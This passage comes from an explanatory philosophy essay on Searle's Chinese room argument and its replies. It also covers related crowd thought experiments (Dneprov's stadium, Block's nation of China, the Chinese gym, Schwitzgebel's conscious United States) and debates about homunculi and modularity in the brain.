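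Both examples are about competence, though. A program can prove theorems without understanding what they are about. Searle could therefore give up the premise for abilities in general and keep it for understanding.

### Would the man know?

Copeland doubts that the narrower premise is any better. He thinks it fails for every ability once a part of a man sends its output directly to the outside world. If the researchers got a man's liver to work like a brain, with its own inputs and outputs, Copeland thinks that for every kind of mental ability, the liver could do things that the man couldn't.

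Searle would answer that a liver running a brain's program understands nothing. But he also holds that brains understand because of their causal powers, and he allows that some other chemistry might have the same powers. If the liver had them, he would have to accept that a part of the man understood something the man didn't. So even on Searle's view, the premise isn't true of every part a man could have.

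It might still be true of a system that consists only of steps the man consciously takes. The best support for this comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper in 1980 and at first thought the argument trivial. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), he argues that it depends entirely on understanding being a conscious state, so that a person can tell whether he understands and can truthfully say so. He grants that we sometimes know things we can't call to mind, as when someone who can't recall a phone number can still dial it. But he thinks a man who exchanged letters in Chinese with a pen-pal for a lifetime, without ever knowing what any of them were about, would be more like a sleepwalker. Harnad thinks nobody means this by understanding a language.

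That is a fair account of how we treat ordinary people. If someone says she doesn't know what a word means, we believe her unless we have a very good reason to think she does. But in ordinary people, whatever understands a word can also affect what they say about it. The man's memorised rules link Chinese symbols only to other Chinese symbols, so they wouldn't let him say in English that the story was about a hamburger, even if something in his head understood it. His report is therefore good evidence about him, but much weaker evidence about a system that can't influence the report. Patients whose cerebral hemispheres have been surgically disconnected also give us reason to doubt that people can always report everything in their heads.

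Harnad's point also leaves room for a second being in the same head who understands Chinese consciously. It rules out saying that the *man* understands Chinese unconsciously, but Harnad needs a different argument against the second being.

### Two subsystems

Searle considered a version of the systems reply on which the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, which have little to do with each other. He objected that they are "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He argued that the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English one that manipulates meaningless symbols by following rules in English. He thought his example had already shown that two systems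 could both pass Turing's test when only one understood anything.

Searle's description of what the Chinese subsystem knows actually describes what the man knows while he follows its rules. Someone who asked in Chinese what a hamburger was would be told that it is something to eat. That doesn't prove that the subsystem knows this, but Searle can't simply report that it doesn't.

The Chinese subsystem needs the English speaker in order to run, but that doesn't limit it to what he understands. He needs his neurons in order to think, and he understands things that none of them does. Searle has a stronger argument when he says that right answers are not enough for understanding, since Block's giant lookup table could give right answers without understanding anything.

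*Searle's Inside Man*, a pseudonymous blog post by Zinbiel, adds a second pair of slots to the room to make it easier to see which system is answering. Chinese messages go through the rulebook as before, and English messages go directly to the man. After a Chinese discussion of a story about burgers, someone asks the man through the English slot whether he knows what they have been talking about. He replies that he had no idea they were talking, though he suspected that it was some sort of language program. The same question, posted in Chinese through the other slot, gets the answer "Of course I know." The man works out the English answer himself, without consulting the rules. Zinbiel compares the man's view of the Chinese conversation to watching a film one pixel at a time and then having to review it.

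If we ask the man the same two questions outdoors, he will write both answers himself, but they will still have different sources. Only the Chinese answer depends on what was in the story, so the English answer isn't evidence that the Chinese system lacks understanding. The Chinese answer isn't evidence of understanding either, because the program would produce it with or without understanding.

### Could the man himself understand Chinese?

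Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that the man understands no Chinese. Restrepo doesn't, and names Schank's co-author Robert Abelson as the one notable early exception. Restrepo asks English-speaking readers to imagine the reverse case, in which a man who knows only Chinese follows rules for English. Someone passes him a message suggesting that they go sailing at the bank. The man might reply that the water is too cold, but not that the bank's guards will throw them out. When he reads a story about Rocky planning his escape from a strong hold, he can answer questions about it as if Rocky were wrestling. If the story is titled "The Prisoner", he answers as if Rocky were in jail. We would explain a native speaker's responses of this kind by saying that she understands English, and Restrepo thinks we should explain the man's in the same way.

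Restrepo also predicts that the man would react as quickly as a native speaker. People recognise "bird" as a word sooner if they have just seen "robin" than if they have seen a row of Xs, and he expects the same of the man. But Searle stipulated only that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and it doesn't follow that the man would recognise "bird" sooner after "robin".

Another of Restrepo's tests has a more serious problem. He supposes that if someone asked the man in Chinese, his own language, what the English word "bank" means, the man would explain both senses because the rulebook would tell him how. Searle's rulebook has no such instructions. If somebody added them, they would link the symbols to a language the man already knew, and he might well learn English from them. Without them, the good answers are as much evidence of understanding in the system as in the man,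 and his sincere statement that he understands nothing counts against crediting him with it.

### Two people in one head

David Cole and Ned Block accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they deny that memorising the rules turns him into the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the result would be closer to a case of multiple personality, with one person in the head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese. The English speaker wouldn't understand what the Chinese speaker was saying, but that wouldn't show that nobody did.

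John Haugeland makes a similar point about Searle's way of testing a theory. Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that the theory says are enough to produce *another* mind. His answer would describe the person carrying out the operations, not the mind he is supposed to be implementing. Chalmers calls this person a "demon" who merely makes one step lead to the next, and thinks the demon's conscious states are irrelevant to the rest of the system. The organisation that would produce a Chinese speaker's experiences is quite different from the one that produces the demon's own.

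An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes an example of Cole's in which the implementers are neurons. Cole imagines that each neuron in his brain is conscious and fully aware of what it does, which is mostly receiving chemicals and releasing them onto its neighbours. He thinks his neurons would find it implausible that this activity produced someone who understood English. They would be wrong, since Cole understands English. The example shows that an implementer may find the true description of what it is doing unbelievable, though it doesn't show that Searle's system understands Chinese.

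The computer scientist Patrick Hayes objects that the man isn't implementing the program. *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) records a debate about the memorised room between Hayes, Harnad, Block and another computer scientist, Donald Perlis. Hayes argued that a program running on a computer causes the machine to do what it does, whereas a man who consciously follows the rules can decide to stop at any moment. Hayes compared him to a programmer who checks some code with pencil and paper. The program isn't really running, on this view, so the man's failure to understand doesn't matter.

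None of the others agreed. Perlis said that a computer's operating system can also break off one job to do another, and we don't say afterwards that the first program was never running. Block thought that deciding to obey a set of rules was one way of becoming a mechanism that the rules control. Harnad asked Hayes whether it mattered if a finger or a motor moved the beads of an abacus. If the beads go through the same states for the same reasons in both cases, the sum is the same. Hayes admitted that he had no exact definition of an implementation. His objection would also conflict with the usual view among believers in strong AI that it doesn't matter what carries out a program.

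### The virtual mind reply

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese. When Searle's paper first appeared, Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested instead that a running program may create a new agent, a virtual mind, that is neither the man nor the man and his rules taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares virtual minds to characters in a video game. A console can run a game with a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who knows only English, and the console itself is neither clever nor stupid. On this view, Searle should be attacking the claim that running the program *creates* understanding of Chinese, whoever has it.

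Cole supports the reply by asking what the Chinese conversation would be like. Schank's programs answered questions about other people in restaurants, so nobody had to ask whose answers they were. If the program could talk about anything, the people outside could also ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would depend on the program and its database, not on Searle's height, breakfast or opinion of Mao. Nothing about his character would affect them except his industriousness. So if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle. We should expect him not to understand them even if someone else does, so his failure doesn't show that no one does.

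Cole's second argument is meant to show that the whole system isn't the understander either. Cole imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Its Chinese answers express different memories and opinions from its Korean answers, and in each language the respondent denies knowing the other. If there are minds behind these answers, one understands Chinese but not Korean, and the other understands Korean but not Chinese. Nothing can both understand Korean and not understand it, so they must be two minds. But there is only one man and one system, and neither can be identical with two different minds. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them.

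The argument depends heavily on its "if" clause. A bilingual novelist could write letters from a Chinese character and a Korean character, each with a life story and no knowledge of the other's language. We would say that the novelist understands both languages and is making things up, not that two more people had come into existence. A supporter of the systems reply can say the same about the program and treat the two denials as part of the fiction.

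Cole could answer that the novelist draws on her own knowledge of both languages, while the man in the room knows neither. That difference rules out the man as the author of the letters, but the system as a whole remains a candidate because it has the rules and the database for both languages. Choosing between one bilingual system and two monolingual minds would take evidence about how the program works. If the Chinese and Korean answers used the same stored information about restaurants, for instance, the case for two entirely separate minds would look weaker.

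Perlis defended a layered version of the reply in the exchange between Hayes and colleagues. On this view, when Searle memorises the program, his brain produces his own mind, and that mind produces a second one by following the rules, much as machine code supports a program in a higher-level language. Nobody can see from the lower level what is happening at the higher one. Perlis's example, like Turing's paper machine, was a man who plays chess without knowing it. Perlis's man plays brilliantly by following very detailed rules about pixels and motors. Harnad denied that this was chess. He said that chess needs a player and that there is "nobody home", only symbols that an onlooker can interpret as moves.

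For chess, it makes little difference who is right. The man's opponent will lose either way, and we can call the play competent without deciding whether anyone was playing. Understanding is harder to treat this way, because it may not exist without someone who understands.

### What Harnad and Penrose say in Searle's defence

Harnad restates Searle's target as computationalism, the theory that mental states are just states of a running program. On this theory the hardware doesn't matter, so any two things that run the same program must have the same mental states. Normally, we can't find out whether another being has a mind, because we can't become that being. But if running the right program is all it takes to understand Chinese, Searle can run it himself and see whether he understands. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Since Searle finds no understanding when he runs the program,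 a computer that runs it has none either.

The periscope shows Searle only his own mind. If running the program created a second mind, looking into the first wouldn't reveal it. Harnad accepts that this is logically possible, and in the exchange between Hayes and colleagues he said that Searle's argument is not a proof. Searle starts from a plausible-sounding theory, draws a conclusion that is hard to believe, and counts that against the theory. Harnad added that we have no proof that a stone doesn't understand Chinese, but we are still right to think it doesn't. The usual explanations for a second personality are things like childhood abuse, and no one has ever acquired one by memorising a lot of meaningless symbols.

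Perlis replied that this begs the question. The theory under discussion predicts that the man will notice nothing, so his noticing nothing can't be evidence against it. Perlis is right, but the man's report doesn't support the theory either, and Harnad can fairly ask for evidence that does. People's knowledge of memory gives them no reason to expect that memorising rules would produce another person. They also have no experience of memorising rules on anything like the scale Searle imagines.

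Harnad defends Searle's argument, but thinks it shows at most that understanding can't consist *entirely* of computation, though computation could still be part of it. If a machine's understanding depended partly on sensors or some other physical process, Searle couldn't take the place of the whole machine by following rules, so the periscope wouldn't work.

In a 2002 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also appeals to plausibility. He imagines a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He finds it very implausible that carrying out the steps could give rise to "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that has no effect on the consciousness of the people who carry them out. Many readers will share his reaction, but Cole's neurons would have shared it too, and it is hard to see why we should trust it in one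 case and not in the other.

### An experiment with letters

Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply on real people and reported the results in 2005. He used the rules of a finite field, a kind of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. In a field of seven numbers, for example, counting starts again at 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters. A participant might learn that F and E together give C without knowing that the letters stood for numbers. The participants first worked from a table and later from memory, like Searle's man when he leaves the room.

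The participants mastered the rules, and those whom Kaernbach had not told about the numbers reported no knowledge of what the letters meant. To look for knowledge they might have but couldn't report, he compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the task was about. The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach could explain the similarity by memory load and by the way one response speeds up another. Both effects can arise from handling the letters as just shapes. He found no trace of hidden knowledge of the arithmetic.

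The result supports Searle's claim that a person can memorise rules for symbols without learning what the symbols mean. Supporters of the virtual mind reply already accept that claim. They say the understanding would belong to someone other than the participant, so they have no reason to expect the participant to gain tacit knowledge of the meanings. The task also involved only a memorised table of sums, which hardly anyone thinks would create a mind, so not finding one here is weak evidence about a program that could discuss subjects as different as breakfast and Mao.

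### What would settle it?

Searle's defenders would have to show that any understanding in the man's head must be *his*, without assuming that nobody else is there. Harnad's point that understanding is conscious doesn't show this. Searle's opponents have to give some reason, apart from the good answers, to think that anything there understands Chinese. They could look for one by changing the story and inspecting the memorised rules, as with the room. Supporters of the virtual mind reply also have to say when a character is a mind, or they will have to count the novelist's characters as people.

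Hayes suggested a test of how separate the two systems in the man would be. While the man is working on a Chinese question, someone asks him in English how it's going, or proposes giving up on the rules and getting a coffee. If he tells them to be quiet because he is trying to keep track of the rules, the English speaker is still in charge. If a Chinese speaker asks what those strange noises are, something other than the English speaker is in charge.

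Hayes also asked whether the man's hand would go down to investigate, without his knowing why, if someone asked in Chinese what was in his left trouser pocket. Harnad replied that this would take a program that could use the man's senses and move his limbs as well as exchange symbols. Searle's rules don't provide for that, so the man would only go on writing.

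## Crowds that carry out a computation

Searle's man does every step himself, so it is easy to mistake him for the whole system. Other thought experiments avoid this confusion by dividing the steps among many people. They concern different mental properties, though, and an answer about one property doesn't necessarily apply to another.

### A stadium that translates Portuguese

In the Soviet science-fiction story *The Game*, Dneprov (1961) asked whether a crowd that translates a sentence is thinking. Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to play a game at Lenin Stadium. They sit on the grass in numbered rectangles and pass binary numbers to their neighbours according to rules. When the narrator hears "one-one-one-zero-one-zero", he passes on only the first four digits. By the third hour he has handled at least seventy numbers. The student next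 to him leaves early because of the heat and boredom, so he gives the numbers meant for her to the man on her left.

The next day Zarubin asks the players whether they know what they were doing, and whether any of them speaks Portuguese. None does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and then the Russian translation they had produced, which the English version of the story gives as "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and Zarubin concludes that somebody left early. The players had acted as the parts of a Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgians stored the program, the Ukrainians the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary.

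Zarubin takes this to prove that machines can't think. The players had no idea what they were doing, so he sees no sense in crediting thoughts to a device made of radio tubes and semiconductors. A delegate called Golovin objects that the players were acting as neurons, and that nobody thinks a single neuron has thoughts, since a thought is the joint product of many neurons. This is the systems reply, made 19 years before Searle published his answer to it. Zarubin retorts that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that no player could conceive of, and Golovin sits down. The retort makes Golovin's idea sound silly but doesn't refute it, because if he was right, the players would have noticed nothing.

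Zarubin makes a better argument when he says that translating the sentence required no thinking. A dictionary and some rules of grammar may be enough for one sentence, and the garbled word suggests that the stadium had little more than that. A translator who understood the sentence would have seen that "ekkedt" wasn't a word and could have guessed the right one. The stadium produced a translation that none of its players could have produced, but any of them could have corrected that word if shown the result. They only saw a few digits at a time, and evidently no rule made anyone check that the result made sense. A better program might have included that check, so the mistake counts against Zarubin's program and not against crowds in general.

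### The nation of China

The best-known crowd comes from Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, which appeared in 1978. Block's main concern was feeling, and pain in particular. His target was functionalism. The simplest version describes a mind by a machine table, which lists what the system will do, and which state it will enter next, for every combination of input and present state. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for a dime:

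| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a nickel | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Someone inserts a dime | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

The table doesn't specify what the states are made of. State 2 is whatever state the machine is in when it has taken one nickel and is waiting for more. On the simplest functionalist view, pain is likewise a state in the far larger table that describes a person.

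Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a crowd of little men in its head, each responsible for one square of the machine table that describes you. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job is to press a particular button and change the card to M when the card reads G and a particular light goes on. Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, who numbered about a billion, and has them run the body for an hour. Each citizen has a two-way radio, and satellites display the letter for the current state where everyone can see it.

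The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known version with telephones. Each citizen whose phone rings calls everyone on their own list, and the pattern of calls copies the pattern of neurons firing in someone in pain. The citizens in this version stand for neurons, whereas in the original they stand for squares in a table.

If functionalism is true and the nation follows your table, the nation is in pain whenever it enters the state that the table identifies with pain. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be the nation, so he doubts that pain is the state the table identifies it with. He admits that a lump of grey matter doesn't seem likely to have feelings either. But we know that brains can have feelings, because we have brains and feelings ourselves, and we have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that the organisers designed the system to mimic us, so its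 design explains its screams and winces better than pain does.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the number of people. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they argued that representing the complexity of a mind would take at least $10^{30{,}000{,}000}$ little men, a crowd too large for anyone to have useful intuitions about. It is easy to see how a table could get this big. One letter stands for a person's entire state of mind, so the table needs a separate square for every combination of things that can vary. A human eye has about 100 million light receptors, and even if each could only be on or off, there would be

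$$2^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{30{,}000{,}000}$$

possible patterns. Block says that his argument needs only a crowd that is possible in principle, however unrealistic. That keeps the argument alive, but we are then consulting our intuitions about a crowd that we can't picture.

### Why doubts about pain don't settle the matter of understanding

Block himself treats pain differently from belief and memory. He imagines identical twins, one of whom has worn lenses since birth that swap red and green. At 21 they use colour words and react to everything in the same way, though it seems that grass looks to one as fire hydrants look to the other. It is much harder to imagine two people who function identically while one believes that the bridge is safe and the ferry isn't, and the other believes the reverse, because they would choose differently when they wanted to cross the river. So a system's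 functional organisation seems to determine its beliefs, even if it doesn't determine how things feel to the system.

Block then imagines a second crowd, organised so that every psychological theory true of us is also true of it. For example, one little man fetches items from a list and another checks whether they match. Suppose psychologists discover that remembering a fact consists in having stored a sentence-like record of it. If one of the little men has stored such a record, we have a reason to say that the system remembers the fact, but no comparable reason to say that it feels anything.

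If understanding is an ability, or a grasp of how things depend on one another, it is like belief and memory, and a crowd that felt no pain might still understand Chinese. Searle holds that understanding depends on consciousness, which would make it more like pain. Only someone who already agrees with him on that point has reason to treat doubts about a crowd's feelings as doubts about its understanding.

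The first nation may still fail to understand anything, for a reason unrelated to feeling. It has to match only the inputs, outputs and states in the table that describes you, and Block notes that the psychology that is true of us need not be true of it. Its state at any moment is a single letter, which doesn't separate its beliefs about restaurants from its beliefs about money, so nobody could tell from the letter whether it used the same belief to answer two different questions.

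### The Chinese gym

During the 1980s, many researchers turned from programs with explicit rules to neural networks, in which many simple units work at the same time. The Churchlands thought the Chinese room argument, with its one man and his rulebook, didn't apply to networks. Searle replied in 1990 with the Chinese gym, his own thought experiment about whether a crowd can understand.

Copeland describes each unit in such a network as a switch that adds up the weighted signals from its neighbours and turns on if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a unit has three neighbours, with connection weights of 1, 2 and 3. When all three are on, the total is 6. If the second weight were −2, the total would be 2. During training, someone compares the network's outputs with the right ones and adjusts the weights after each mistake, until the network also gives right answers for inputs it wasn't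 trained on.

In the gym, men who speak only English act as the units and connections. Searle says that with the right adjustments they could give correct answers to questions in Chinese. But none of them knows any Chinese, and he thinks the system as a whole has no way to learn what a Chinese word means. Copeland suggests that the players might hand a neighbour green tokens to encourage him to switch on and red ones to discourage him, with the number of tokens representing the weight. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many, and changes it when the trainer shouts an instruction.

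Copeland finds two inferences in the argument. In the first, Searle concludes that the gym doesn't understand Chinese because no player does. The Churchlands had already objected to this inference, and in a later paper Copeland called the fallacy "even more glaring" than in the room. The man in the room at least carries out every step, while a player in the gym only hands over a few tokens. In the stadium, one could say that the Russian team had the dictionary, but a network has no such team, because every connection helps to store everything the network has learned.

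Searle's second inference is that because the gym doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the network it simulates. Many people will feel that a hall full of men swapping tokens doesn't understand Chinese, whatever they think of the first inference. Copeland replies that even if the gym doesn't understand, nothing follows about the network. Searle often points out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. By the same reasoning, a simulation may lack understanding even if the thing it simulates has it.

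Copeland allows one exception. An exact simulation of a computation is that computation, so if the gym copied the network exactly and still didn't understand, neither would the network. But he estimates that the network might have a quadrillion connections. If each player handled a thousand of them, the gym would need a trillion players, over a hundred times as many people as are now alive. Searle could stipulate that the gym manages it anyway, but Copeland replies that he has no firm intuitions about a world in which that could happen.

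Searle also offered an argument that doesn't depend on the gym. A machine that works one step at a time can compute whatever a parallel one can. The man in the room could therefore simulate the whole network alone, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Copeland thinks this argument fails for the same reasons, since the man is again only part of a simulation.

### Neurons that can't believe it

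Zarubin and Searle both treat the workers' ignorance as evidence about the whole. Cole's example of conscious neurons gives a reason not to. If Zarubin asked the neurons whether they were together producing someone who understands English, they would wrongly answer "No!", as confidently as the mathematicians did.

Cole's example is effective because we know the right answer independently. It shows that the components' opinion about the whole can be worthless even when they all agree. But those of us who doubt that the nation of China is in pain are judging it from outside, not as components, so the example bears on our intuition only by analogy.

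### Can a rule exclude crowds?

A functionalist who finds minds made of people absurd could exclude them. Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, did this when he proposed that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that can each feel pain, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single sufferer.

Block shows that the rule is hard to word correctly. If it excludes only wholes that consist entirely of sentient parts, it doesn't exclude the nation of China, because the nation's artificial body isn't sentient. If it excludes every whole with a sentient part, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites can't feel pain. The best version excludes wholes in which the sentient parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

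Block objects to this version with a story about tiny people in another part of the universe, much smaller than our elementary particles. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like our matter. You settle there without knowing this, and after a few years of eating the food and breathing the air, your body consists mostly of spaceships. The crews play a crucial role in making your brain work, so by Putnam's rule you can no longer feel pain. But your synapses work as they always did, and you still complain when you stub your toe. Block thinks you would clearly still feel pain, and that the rule is therefore wrong.

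That seems right. If the spaceship crews don't matter, the trouble with the nation of China can't just be that its parts have minds of their own. Block suggests that we accept the colonist because nothing in his psychology or neurophysiology has changed, whereas the nation may differ from us in both.

Another rule of this kind has strange results too. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that when one system that integrates information contains another, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) applies this rule to an election. With enough voters and enough questions on the ballot, one more postal vote would at some point make the electorate more integrated than any voter, and every voter would lose consciousness without anyone noticing.

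### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should stop looking for ways to deny that groups are conscious. By materialism he means the view that we are conscious because of how our matter is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens with very different bodies would be too if they behaved much as we do.

He then invents two species of alien. The supersquids have brains spread over a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light, so they can send their limbs off across the ocean without interrupting a thought. The antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. They settle on Earth, join our companies and love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. If we accept that both species are conscious, we can't deny that a system is conscious just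 because there are gaps between its parts or because the parts are animals. Block's remark about mimicry doesn't apply to the antheads either, since they evolved and nobody designed them to imitate us.

The next step is to ask whether the United States has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious. One is the exchange of a great deal of information. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^3$ connections each, which makes $10^{14}$ connections. The United States has about $3 \times 10^8$ people, with about $10^8$ light receptors in an eye. If Schwitzgebel counts only one three-hundredth of what these receptors take in as information from other people, he gets

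$$\frac{3 \times 10^8 \times 10^8}{300} = 10^{14}.$$

He accepts that the quantity of information isn't enough, since a huge download could match it. But the United States also pursues goals and monitors itself. Its army goes around a mountain in its path, its Census Bureau counts its people, and its State Department announces its position to other countries. He thinks the country responds to opportunities and threats at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

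Materialists have several ways to resist, and Schwitzgebel discusses some that philosophers suggested to him in correspondence:

- Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others, much as a column of mercury is a thermometer only because people use it as one. Schwitzgebel replies that the citizens are parts of the country, not outside users.
- Daniel Dennett thought that calling the country conscious was misleading more than false, because it is so unlike a person. Schwitzgebel answers that we can call it conscious without assuming that its anger feels anything like ours.
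- David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. An anthead with two intelligent drivers who talk to each other would have the same defect.

A materialist could also insist on the fast, synchronised signals found in brains, or on neurons themselves. Schwitzgebel thinks that either requirement would unfairly exclude aliens who talk and act as we do.

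His reply to Chalmers is that a rabbit may spot a snake mostly through its visual system, which then passes the result to the rest of the animal, so a conscious being may owe much of its ability to its subsystems. That is a fair point about consciousness, but Chalmers's suggestion does more to weaken any claim that the country *understands* something. When the army goes around the mountain, plenty of soldiers can see the mountain. To credit the country with an understanding that its citizens lack, we would need an example of something it can explain or predict that none of them can.

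Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed another principle for denying that the country is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that the principle might not exclude every real group, made a group's consciousness depend oddly on its members' internal structure, and looked ad hoc. Much the same objections applied to Putnam's rule.

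Schwitzgebel isn't sure what he has established. He may have given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or given a reason to distrust theories meant to cover every possible mind. Even if the United States is conscious, it may not understand very much, like the rabbit he compares it to.

### How much an intuition about a crowd is worth

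Block's principle is that we should reject a doctrine that leads to an absurd conclusion if nothing else supports the conclusion, nobody can explain the absurdity away, and we have no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. Under this principle, the intuition that a billion people with radios don't make up one further mind puts the burden of proof on the functionalist. That is reasonable, because anyone who says they do should have to give a reason. But the intuition stops being trustworthy once there is a good reason, just as the feeling that the earth stands still did after Copernicus.

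Our intuitions also respond to things that shouldn't matter. Most of us would accept an anthead as a colleague but dismiss the idea that a nation could have a headache, though in both cases a crowd of animals serves as the brain. It probably helps that the anthead has a face and talks at a speed we can tolerate.

We may have little besides intuition for judging whether Block's nation feels pain, because it would wince either way. Translation is much easier to check. Zarubin only had to compare two sentences, and the word "ekkedt" is better evidence about the stadium than the opinions of all 1,400 mathematicians. Understanding, in the sense of explaining, predicting and handling new cases, is closer to translation, because we could give a crowd a changed story or a damaged sentence, see how it responds, and trace which members' work the answer depended on.

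## A brain whose halves have been separated

Everyone in this debate accepts that the human brain supports understanding, though it consists largely of narrow parts, neurons that add up incoming signals and send one on. People understand French, restaurants and the tides with such a brain. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of some patients' brains for medical reasons. The brain is therefore a good case for studying how parts that understand nothing could produce understanding, and how much they must share to do so.

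### Dividing the work until a machine can do it

We can't explain how people recognise faces by saying that the eyes send a picture to an inner part of the brain, which looks at it and knows whose face it is. That part would need the very ability we wanted to explain, and we would have to look for another such part inside it. Dennett proposed a solution in the 1970s, and the philosopher William Lycan developed it in the 1980s. They held that an explanation may use inner agents as long as each is less intelligent than the person and can itself be explained in the same way.

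Recognising a face might need one sub-agent that finds the face in the picture, another that measures the distances between its features, and a third that compares these measurements with stored ones. None of them recognises anybody. The third is made of simpler sub-agents that subtract one number from another, add up the differences and check whether the total is below a limit. After enough divisions, each job is something like passing on a signal when two others arrive together. A switch can do that, so no intelligent agent remains to be explained. Lycan stressed that there are many levels between a person and a neuron, and that whatever does a single job at one level is an organised group of parts at the level below.

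This strategy shows how a whole can be competent at something that none of its parts can do. It also suggests that nobody will find a part of the brain that does the understanding, because a successful explanation of understanding has to end in parts that don't understand.

Dennett and Lycan assume, however, that every intelligent task divides completely in this way. Programs that recognise faces or play chess show that some tasks do. Searle would say that understanding doesn't, and that at some stage of the division Dennett has replaced it with competence. If Searle means that consciousness is missing, the two sides again disagree about what understanding requires.

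The strategy also depends on how the parts are organised, since a box full of the right switches doesn't recognise faces. The stored measurements have to reach the comparing sub-agent together with the new ones, and its result has to reach whatever controls speech, or the person won't be able to say the name. The explanation therefore has to describe which part passes what to which, as well as the simple job each part does.

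### Does it make sense to say that part of a brain understands?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that talk of sub-agents is a conceptual mistake. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) describes their charge that neuroscientists apply to the parts of an animal psychological words that make sense only for the whole animal. We say that someone understands a story because of what she says and does, and a patch of cortex doesn't say or do anything of that kind.

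This charge goes further than the fallacy of division, where the conclusion about the part makes sense but may be false. Bennett and Hacker think that "her visual cortex understood the picture" is neither true nor false, because nobody has given the sentence a meaning. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they explained that they were clarifying the concepts neuroscientists use, not offering empirical theories.

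Dennett accepts part of this. Metapsychology's *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review of the book that collects the exchange, reports that he agrees neuroscientists need to use their terms more carefully. He also agrees that only a person understands or decides in the full sense. But he thinks parts of the brain do things similar enough to deciding and remembering for the words to be useful in a weaker sense, which weakens further each time a part is divided into smaller parts. Chess players similarly predict a computer's next move by asking what it is trying to achieve. Dennett's strategy depends on this weakening, because a part that understood in the full sense would bring back the problem of the inner viewer.

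The book chapter *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and that neuroscientists who know about it don't endorse it. Dennett seems to have the stronger argument about explanation. A neuroscientist could say that a circuit stores measurements instead of saying that it "remembers" a face, and the explanation would be just as good. Bennett and Hacker's warning is still useful when someone draws conclusions from the wording. If a part of a brain "understands" only in a very weak sense, we can infer little from that about what the person understands.

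### Why modules alone may not be enough

Jerry Fodor asked what information the brain's narrow parts can use. In 1983 he listed nine features of what he called a module and treated informational encapsulation as the most important, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). When an encapsulated system processes an input, it can use only that input and its own information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, so your visual system apparently can't use what you learned by measuring.

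Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language are modules. The evidence for this is mixed. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence ends with "axle" and "peel" if it ends with "orange". Their understanding of the rest of the sentence seems to influence what they hear.

Fodor's more important claim was that deciding what to believe can't be the work of modules. Suppose you see a light in your neighbour's window. Whether you should conclude that she is at home may depend on her remark last week about a trip to Lisbon, on what you know about lamp timers, and on a newspaper report about burglaries. Nobody could list in advance everything that might be relevant. Fodor said the same of science, where "our botany constrains our astronomy" provided we can think of a way to connect them. He added that we judge a hypothesis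 partly by how simple and conservative it would make our beliefs as a whole, which nobody can judge from a few of them. An encapsulated system has access to only a few, so Fodor concluded that central thought isn't modular.

Fodor's argument is about belief, but it also applies to understanding if understanding means grasping how things depend on one another. The light, the trip and the timer belong to different subjects, and someone who could think about only one subject at a time wouldn't understand why the light is on. Fodor drew the gloomy conclusion for psychology that the more widely a mental process draws on what we know, the less anybody understands the process.

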